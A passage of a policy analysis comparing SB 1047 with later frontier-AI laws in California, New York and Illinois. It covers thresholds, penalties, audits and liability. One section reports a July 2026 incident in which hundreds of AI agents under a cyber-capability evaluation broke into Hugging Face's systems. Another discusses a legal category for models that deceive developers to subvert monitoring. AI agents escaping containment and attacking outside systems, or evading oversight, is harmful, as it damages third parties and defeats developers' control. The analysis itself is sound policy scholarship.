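The first premise is accurate, but Newsom drew a misleading contrast from it. He wrote that the key issue was whether to set the threshold by cost and computation or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of those factors. SB 1047 did both. A model's size determined whether its developer had to assess it, and the findings then affected which safeguards reasonable care required and whether the developer could release the model. Evaluating every model regardless of size would have meant testing those of startups and universities too.

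The second premise was reasonable in 2024 and has held up fairly well. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Such a model could be dangerous at a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. Developers can also "distil" a large model by training a small one on its outputs, which gives the small model many of the same abilities. The AI researcher Ashwinee Panda called Newsom's point "remarkably prescient" for this reason. A distilled model would usually have been neither a covered model nor a copy of one, so the company that made it would have had no duties under the bill.

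However, danger from small models is a reason to cover them too, not to exempt the large ones. Suppose that large and small models each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that SB 1047 would have halved the risk from the large ones. The bill would then have reduced the combined risk from about 4% to about 3%. Michael Cohen, one of the critics Mowshowitz quoted, said that the Legislature could have begun with the biggest models and extended the law later.

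Newsom's argument therefore depends on the third premise. In the example, the veto made people safer only if false confidence in SB 1047 would have raised the risk from small models by more than one percentage point. This could have happened if legislators believed they had solved the problem and stopped working on it, or if companies took less care with models just below the threshold. But Newsom gave no evidence that either was likely.

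He also did not apply this reasoning to other bills. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the Office of the Governor listed the AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. One of them, AB 2655, required online platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content, but only if they had at least a million users in California. Deceptive content on smaller platforms can also mislead voters, but people would not normally consider that a reason to exempt large platforms.

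Newsom's demand for adaptability was a better argument. If dangerous abilities had appeared in models that cost $10 million to train, the Government Operations Agency could not have lowered the $100 million figure to cover them, and the Legislature would have had to amend the law. The concern was plausible, since the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, released less than three months after the veto, reportedly cost less than $10 million. The natural remedy for this flaw was to let the agency lower both figures, which would probably have alarmed many of the people who wanted a veto.

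Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" rather than large technology companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that Newsom had just criticised the bill for exempting small models, an exemption meant to protect small companies. Newsom's argument implied that the state should regulate the kind of developer that Pelosi praised the veto for sparing.

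*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Wiener's office, makes a similar complaint, that according to Newsom the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms don't strictly contradict each other, since a law can cover too few developers and demand too much of those it covers. Someone who believed this would want lighter duties for more companies, but Newsom did not propose such a law. Wiener added that he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while there was still time to amend the bill.

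### Where and how people use a model

The fourth premise fits many of the harms AI causes. A model that recommends films needs less scrutiny than the same model recommending treatment for cancer patients. Reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana explained Newsom's concern by noting that small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while large ones may only answer customers' questions. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on the developer of a small model that ran part of a power grid, even though the model's failure could have caused more than $500 million in damage.

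Regulating AI by whether it is used in a high-risk setting works badly for weapons, because a person who wants help making a nerve agent can ask a general chatbot at home, which is not a high-risk setting by any ordinary definition. Mowshowitz wrote that once a developer has made a sufficiently capable model public, people will use it however they like, and that the state cannot enforce use restrictions on people who have their own copy of the weights.

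Newsom also exaggerated how far the bill reached into everyday uses. A bank that used a covered model to sort its email would have had no duties as a developer. The company that trained the model would have had the same basic duties whether its customers sorted email or designed drugs, because the same model was available for both. The bill also took some account of context, since its ban on release depended partly on who would have access to the model.

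Lofgren and Eshoo had offered a more promising version of this argument in August. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Instructions for making a virus are of little use without laboratory equipment and genetic material, and controls on those would work whether the attacker used a large model, a small one or none. This is a strong argument for regulating laboratory supplies, but such rules would not help against cyberattacks, which may require only a computer and an internet connection. A state worried about biological weapons could reasonably want developers to take precautions as well.

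Rules on use might also have been harder on small businesses than SB 1047, because they can apply to every company that adopts the technology, while SB 1047 would have put most of its duties on a handful of developers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, warned about this after the veto, pointing to California's requirement that would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. He feared that governments would extend such rules to the wider economy.

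### The demand for evidence

Newsom's last premise raises the question of what evidence a legislature should have before it regulates a catastrophe that has not happened. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued that there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law, because standards, benchmarks and tests for AI safety were underdeveloped. They also cited research disputing earlier claims that language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow.

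Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write it. Their involvement shows that informed people took the danger seriously, but it does not measure the danger. Newsom was right that nobody had good forecasts of when models would be able to help with mass killing.

Newsom had also ruled out waiting for a catastrophe, so the evidence would have to come from testing and forecasting. SB 1047 would have produced some of it by requiring developers to assess their largest models and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. By vetoing the bill for lack of evidence, he gave up one way of collecting more. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's central requirement. This weakens the possible defense that the state should gather information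 before imposing legal duties.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the core of SB 1047 was to require meaningful safety policies and some way to check that developers followed them, which he called a prerequisite for a large and thriving AI industry. He added that many people would have to work together to find the right rules for AI, and welcomed Newsom's agreement on that point. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", saying that catastrophic threats might develop quickly.

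### Requests for a veto

Many people lobbied Newsom, and some observers thought the lobbying mattered more than the reasons he gave for his veto. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), eight House Democrats asked him on August 15 to veto the bill: Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring demonstrable harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

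Pelosi issued her own statement against the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Investors including Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against it too. After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism" and economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism".

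Some of the opponents' arguments reappear in the message. Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "specific, known risks", much as the House Democrats had, and his complaint about how the bill treated the use of models resembles NetChoice's objection that it regulated their development instead of their misuse. He disagreed with his allies on other points. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised his decision and repeated that this was a matter for the federal government, a position Newsom had declined to take.

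Supporters lobbied him as well. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry urged him to sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Elon Musk also backed the bill. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, used a question that Ball had helped to word and found 62% of respondents in favour and 25% against. Most voters had probably thought little about the bill, so the poll may not measure how much they cared.

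Before he decided, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was one of those rare bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. At a technology conference in September, he said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted rules to support risk-taking but not recklessness.

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom vetoed the bill for covering too few models. He thought the governor was worried about the effect on industry, gave in to lobbying, or was protecting his presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper also blamed lobbyists. Their best evidence is Newsom's earlier warning about the bill's "chilling effect", a worry about too much regulation. He therefore probably would not have signed a broader bill with the same duties. But the warning does not show that lobbyists determined his decision, since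 he could have sincerely shared their worry, and his motives do not affect whether his arguments are sound.

According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the veto by asking the members of Congress who had requested it to take up nationally the parts of the bill they had praised. Lofgren and Eshoo had endorsed its whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements.

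### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for AI, based on the analysis of capabilities and risks that he said SB 1047 lacked. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released its final report on June 17.

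*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill and contains no new forecast of the kind Newsom seemed to want. It draws mainly on existing research, company documents and the history of other industries, and acknowledges that experts still disagree about whether AI will advance slowly or extremely fast.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that good policy can rely on simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harms that have already occurred. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. This argument weakens Newsom's objection to the evidence behind SB 1047, because the bill's supporters had relied on similar reasoning.

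Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from companies' tests of their own models, and outsiders could not be sure that every developer was testing as carefully.

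#### Thresholds

The report compares four kinds of threshold for deciding which developers or models a law should cover.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | Earliest time of measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with influential models |
| Cost | Computing used for training | Before training, as an estimate | Poor guide to risk, and quickly out of date |
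| Model | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | After training | No agreement on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers may not know, especially with open-weight models |

Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone, suggesting that it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. They were less keen on monetary cost, which is hard to measure consistently across companies. They also wanted officials to be able to update a measure's value or replace the measure entirely.

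Much of this could support Newsom's position. SB 1047 gave the state no power to replace its measures, and it required protocols and annual audits for every covered model, even one that tests had shown to be harmless. In the bill's defense, however, several of its duties applied before training began, when a developer can estimate a model's cost but cannot yet test its capabilities. A law that relied only on "actual risks" could not have triggered those duties in time.

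Outside experts who commented on the draft were also divided. Some defended compute thresholds as necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commended the draft for recognising that different policies call for different criteria. A rule against discrimination in hiring, for example, should cover different systems from a rule on biological weapons. This is a useful correction to Newsom's message, in which he judged a law about catastrophes partly by whether it took sensitive data into account.

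#### Liability

The report proposes no liability rule, although its historical examples show why one might matter. In 1988, a graduate student released a program that spread to 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. A court punished him, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that when lawmakers do not act, oversight largely falls to the courts, which respond after the event and one case at a time.

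Their account of the tobacco industry has a similar lesson. Cigarette companies concealed what they knew about cancer, and litigation eventually exposed it. A 1998 settlement led to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years, but it came decades after the companies learned of the danger. The writers argued that published and independently checked safety practices would make careful AI developers less vulnerable to lawsuits and careless ones more vulnerable. SB 1047 would have worked similarly, by making a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

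The group Newsom appointed did not say who should be able to sue, what a plaintiff should have to prove or how large a penalty should be. During the consultation, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) included comments on liability and insurance, but the final report's summary of the feedback does not cover either subject. The group therefore gave Newsom little guidance on the "severe consequences" he had called for, beyond observing that fines had helped to deter the misuse of pesticides.

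The report was more useful for the transparency requirements in the next bill, Wiener's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations and said it was much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In a statement released by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the legislation.

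SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, so a small specialised model can fall outside it just as easily. Newsom may have accepted the threshold because the new law required less of developers, so a mistake about which models to cover would do less harm. But he had told the Senate a year earlier that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that objection applies equally to the law he signed.

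## Penalties in the laws that followed: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and it lets the Attorney General seek a fine from those that don't. It imposes no duty of reasonable care, and the maximum fine does not depend on how much harm a breach contributes to. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, both due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

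### What California punishes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law sets no threshold for training cost.

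A large frontier developer has to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the counterpart of SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be.

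The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a large frontier developer does any of four things:

1. Fails to publish a required document or send it to the state.
2. Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
3. Fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it.
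4. Fails to comply with its own framework.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. The law does not mention damages or authorize the Attorney General to seek injunctions, but it leaves existing remedies in place, so the Attorney General might seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law. An injunction could make a company follow its framework but probably could not make it write a better one.

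The law does not specify how to count violations. If a company promises in its framework to run five tests before each release and skips all five for one release, the Attorney General could allege five violations and ask for $5 million. The company would reply that it broke only one duty because there was only one release.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A company that spent $400 million of investors' money on training and had revenue of $100 million could neglect these duties without facing a fine, though SB 1047 would have covered it. However, employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can sue any frontier developer that punishes them for reporting a danger.

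### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

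SB 53's figure of 50 people is an improvement on SB 1047, which never defined "mass casualties". But its damage threshold of $1 billion is twice as high, and its definition treats hacking more narrowly. The earlier attack on the water utilities, a critical harm under SB 1047, falls outside SB 53's definition because it caused only $700 million of damage. It would probably fall outside even at $2 billion, because a person directed the attack. A developer could therefore leave such attacks out of its framework, even though the Legislature listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern in the law's findings.

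SB 53 also improved the exclusion for public information. SB 1047 left unclear whether a recipe scattered across forty technical papers was public. SB 53 excludes information only if people can get it "in a substantially similar form" from another source, so the scattered recipe is not excluded. That source also cannot be a foundation model of any size, so a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing to a small downloadable one that gives the same answer.

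### What legislators cut from SB 53

According to an analysis by the California Legislature's staff, late amendments reduced the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. The amendments also added the good-faith exemption for false statements, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Instead of having to publish their assessments of the risks of internal use, developers now send the state confidential summaries.

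An earlier version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. It requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using outside assessors, and a company that rarely uses them can comply by saying so.

*California's SB 53*, a comparison with SB 1047 by the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, describes the new law as focused on the deployment stage. That is mostly right, because SB 53 drops the duties SB 1047 imposed before training. But the framework it requires must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

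Newsom had asked for a law that could keep pace with the technology, and SB 53 only partly meets that request. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began much closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and his colleagues introduced it on March 5, 2025. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, an early text allowed penalties of up to 5% of total compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, half of SB 1047's rates. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York* records two more features that SB 1047 also had, a bar on contracts that waive liability and a rule on companies that use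 their corporate structure to avoid liability.

The version that the Legislature passed in June 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces in full, replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These equal the percentage-based maximums for a model that cost $200 million in computing, and are lower for more expensive models. For a $1 billion model, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

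The passed version still contained SB 1047's most demanding rule. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the Attorney General could seek an injunction or a penalty without showing that anyone had been hurt. SB 1047's enrolled text was less strict because it required harm or an imminent risk for a penalty.

It also covered some small models, since a model distilled from a larger one counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This looks like an answer to Newsom's complaint about small models, but the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have had none.

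New York legislators changed the rule on harm by third parties in developers' favour before they passed the bill. Under the early text that MultiState described, such harm counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The passed version set three conditions:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
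3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

Suppose a terrorist uses a model's help to make a biological weapon that seriously injures 150 people. The model made the attack much easier, which meets the early test. The second condition of the passed version is harder to meet, because the developer might have known that such an attack was possible but estimated the chance at 1%. Few people would call that a "probable consequence" of releasing the model, even though a 1% chance of such an attack could well be an unreasonable risk.

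The passed text of New York's RAISE Act gave no agency the power to make rules on what counted as "unreasonable risk". The Attorney General would have had to sue, and a court would have decided. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill left state agencies to refine the term. Its underlying worry about uncertainty was fair, though, since nobody could have told a developer in advance which risks would count as unreasonable.

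Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that legislators later passed as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* records a Senate vote of 58 to 1 for the amendment. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier text and replaced it with a close copy of SB 53. It removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, along with the Attorney General's express power to seek injunctions. Under its own terms, the June text took effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the ban may briefly have been in force. The amendment also adopted California's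 $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The RAISE Act's maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Mondaq, so the higher maximum for later violations may have been a concession to the bill's sponsors.

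New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, emphasises a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations and will charge developers for its costs. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final law leaves out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

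New York still bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, and pay their share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 for a whole year. The law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

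### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond California and New York.

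Illinois SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. That bill also required annual audits at the time, so the audit requirement alone cannot explain OpenAI's opposition.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to have a framework and hire an auditor starting January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the work but cannot make the payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

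In the report, the auditor has to state whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, identify any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. An Illinois auditor mainly has to compare what a company wrote with what it did, and could give a clean report to a company with a poor plan.

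Illinois SB 315 sets the same penalties as New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and applies them to companies that skip the required audit. If an audit cost $1.5 million, a company could save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine. Skipping a second could bring a fine of up to $3 million, which gives the company a reason to comply.

Illinois also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

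### From harm to disclosure

The table compares the enrolled text of SB 1047 with the three laws as enacted, using the amended text for New York.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm; write, publish and follow a protocol; hire auditors | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; make no false statements | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus an annual audit |
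| Standard of care | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None beyond the developer's own framework | None beyond the developer's own framework | None beyond the developer's own framework |
| Harm required | For a penalty, actual harm or an imminent risk; for an injunction, none | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
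| Damages | Yes, in a suit by the Attorney General | No | No | No |
| Private suits | No new right, except for whistleblowers | No new right, except for whistleblowers | Expressly none under the act | Expressly none under the act |
| Misuse by third parties | Counted if the model materially enabled the harm | No liability for the misuse itself | No liability for the misuse itself; the developer may blame others | No liability for the misuse itself |

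SB 1047 would have made developers pay for harm caused by careless development. The later laws mainly fine companies for failing to disclose information or for departing from a plan they chose themselves. The findings of the California and New York laws keep some of the older approach, stating that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but nobody can sue a developer for ignoring that statement.

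The three laws resemble Anthropic's July 2024 proposal in that developers publish plans and face penalties for dishonesty about them. The laws go further by making the plans themselves enforceable. But they omit the most important part of the proposal, a developer's share of liability after a catastrophe, and leave that to existing law.

### Clear duties and weak plans

The best argument for this approach is that compliance is easy to check. The Attorney General can show that a framework was missing from a company's website on the day of a release, or that an incident report was late, without hiring scientific experts. A developer can check its own compliance without asking a lawyer to predict what a jury will consider reasonable. Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 1047 was vague, but that objection would hardly apply to a 15-day deadline.

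SB 53 is also stricter than SB 1047 on breaches of procedure that hurt nobody. It allows a fine for a late incident report, which would rarely have led to a penalty under SB 1047's enrolled text.

A third advantage is that developers can try different precautions while the science is unsettled, and the published frameworks let outsiders compare them. California's legislature presented this as the purpose of the law in its findings, noting that companies had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily but that not all were consistent or complete.

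The main objection is that a company with a weak plan faces no penalty as long as it follows the plan. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, then rushes the tests and releases such a model. A second company promises only that its executives will consider the test results before each release. They do so briefly and release an equally dangerous model. The first company faces a fine of up to $1 million, while the second faces none. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop both releases, and to penalise either company if its breach of the law led to its model hurting someone.

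The laws also don't prohibit a company from weakening its framework after publishing it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this would let a developer drop a promise, release a model the next day and announce the change three weeks later. But leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading statement, and a court might not accept the change as genuine.

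Requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects sets a low minimum, which New York raises somewhat by requiring more detail. Publication may also embarrass a company whose plan is much thinner than its rivals', and a thin plan could be used as evidence of carelessness in a negligence case. Neither pressure is reliable when a company is in a hurry. Anthropic had warned Newsom about this weakness in 2024.

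The small fines make this problem worse. In the earlier example, further testing would have cost a developer $53 million, mostly in delayed sales. If the developer's framework promised that testing, breaking the promise would save the $53 million and risk a fine of $1 million. Even a developer certain of being caught would be $52 million better off. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, though it would not have applied to every breach.

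### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how differently the two designs would work. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents whose cyber abilities OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

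The following analysis of the two texts is not a legal finding. It assumes that SB 1047 had become law, that the model was large and expensive enough to be covered, that nobody was injured, and that the damage was far below $500 million.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would first have had to deal with an exemption. The pre-release duties, including the ban on unreasonable risk, did not cover a model the developer was using only for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI could have argued that its agents were under evaluation throughout. The Attorney General could have replied that an evaluation is not reasonable if the agents can reach a stranger's computers. The enrolled text did not specify whether "reasonable" referred to the purpose of a test or the care taken in running it.

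The duties that began before training had no such exemption. They included following the safety and security protocol and taking reasonable care over other precautions, and they would have been the Attorney General's best grounds. The dispute would have been over whether a careful developer would have isolated the agents better, or noticed the attack sooner than a week after it ended.

On these assumptions, the break-in itself would not have been a critical harm, so the Attorney General would have had to show that poor containment created an unreasonable risk of something much worse. Supporting that argument, agents that can break into one company might also be able to break into a hospital or a power company. OpenAI could have answered that the agents' target was neither, and that a catastrophe was never likely.

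If the Attorney General had proved a breach, the condition for a penalty would have been easier to meet, because any resulting theft or harm to property was enough. Damaging Hugging Face's systems or taking its data could have qualified. If the model had cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million. The Attorney General could also have sought an order stopping similar evaluations until OpenAI had improved its containment.

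SB 1047 would probably have required a report as well. Its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. If OpenAI first had grounds on July 20 to reasonably believe that such an incident had occurred, the report would have been due by July 23.

SB 53 was in force in July, but the break-in may not have counted as a critical safety incident. Three of the law's four categories require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of these occurred on the assumptions above. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. An evaluation of hacking ability is not obviously designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion might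 not have applied. The state would still have had to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

If the event met that test, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, or by August 4 if it discovered the event on July 20. If the event did not meet the test, SB 53 required no incident report, even though hundreds of AI agents had carried out a break-in. In that case, the 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois would not apply to a similar event next year either, because both laws use California's definition.

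The other possible violation concerns OpenAI's own framework. The law required the framework to cover the risks of internal use, and probably how the company contains agents during tests. If OpenAI broke a specific promise about containment, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation. The case might be fairly quick, since nobody would have to prove that the risk was unreasonable. If OpenAI promised little about containment in the framework, there might be no case.

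On these assumptions, the state would have had a difficult case under SB 1047 but could have sought a large penalty. Its case under SB 53 would be easier, provided that OpenAI had made the right promise, but the possible penalty would be small.

### Enforcement so far

California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced any suit under SB 53 by early October 2026. The other two laws are not yet in force.

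At least one developer has been publicly accused of a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Fortune, it said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute weakens the claim that self-chosen plans are easy to check, because a court would have to interpret the company's own wording, and the company might benefit if that wording is vague.

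The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how well developers are complying, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives these documents, does not have to start producing anonymised annual summaries of incidents until January 1, 2027.

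## Liability for the harm itself since the veto

The disclosure laws leave compensation for a disaster to existing law. If an intruder used a frontier model to do $700 million of damage to California's water utilities today, the state could at most fine the developer under SB 53, and the utilities would have to sue for negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described suits under existing law as a key near-term way to seek redress, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. Since 2025, legislators have made some proposals that would help plaintiffs in such suits and others that would help developers.

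### SB 813 and the defence for certified models

As first proposed in 2025, SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let a developer submit its model to a private body designated by the Attorney General, called a multistakeholder regulatory organization. If that body certified the model, the developer would have had a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, called this "near total immunity".

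In the water utility case, a careless developer would have owed the utilities nothing if its model was certified on the day of the attack. The defence also covered businesses that used a certified model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software, puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

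Certification was voluntary, so the bill had to offer developers something in return. The bill also required developers to show "heightened care", which sounds stricter than ordinary negligence law. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could update safety standards as the technology changed, while government agencies would struggle to do so.

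The committee's staff doubted that developers would stay careful once certified. They expected a "check-the-box" approach, and warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to become a certifier. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules could have reduced the problem with certifiers, but a developer that discovered a danger after certification would still have had little financial reason to act on it.

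The staff compared SB 1047 to a floor, which many people had considered too high, and SB 813 to a ceiling.

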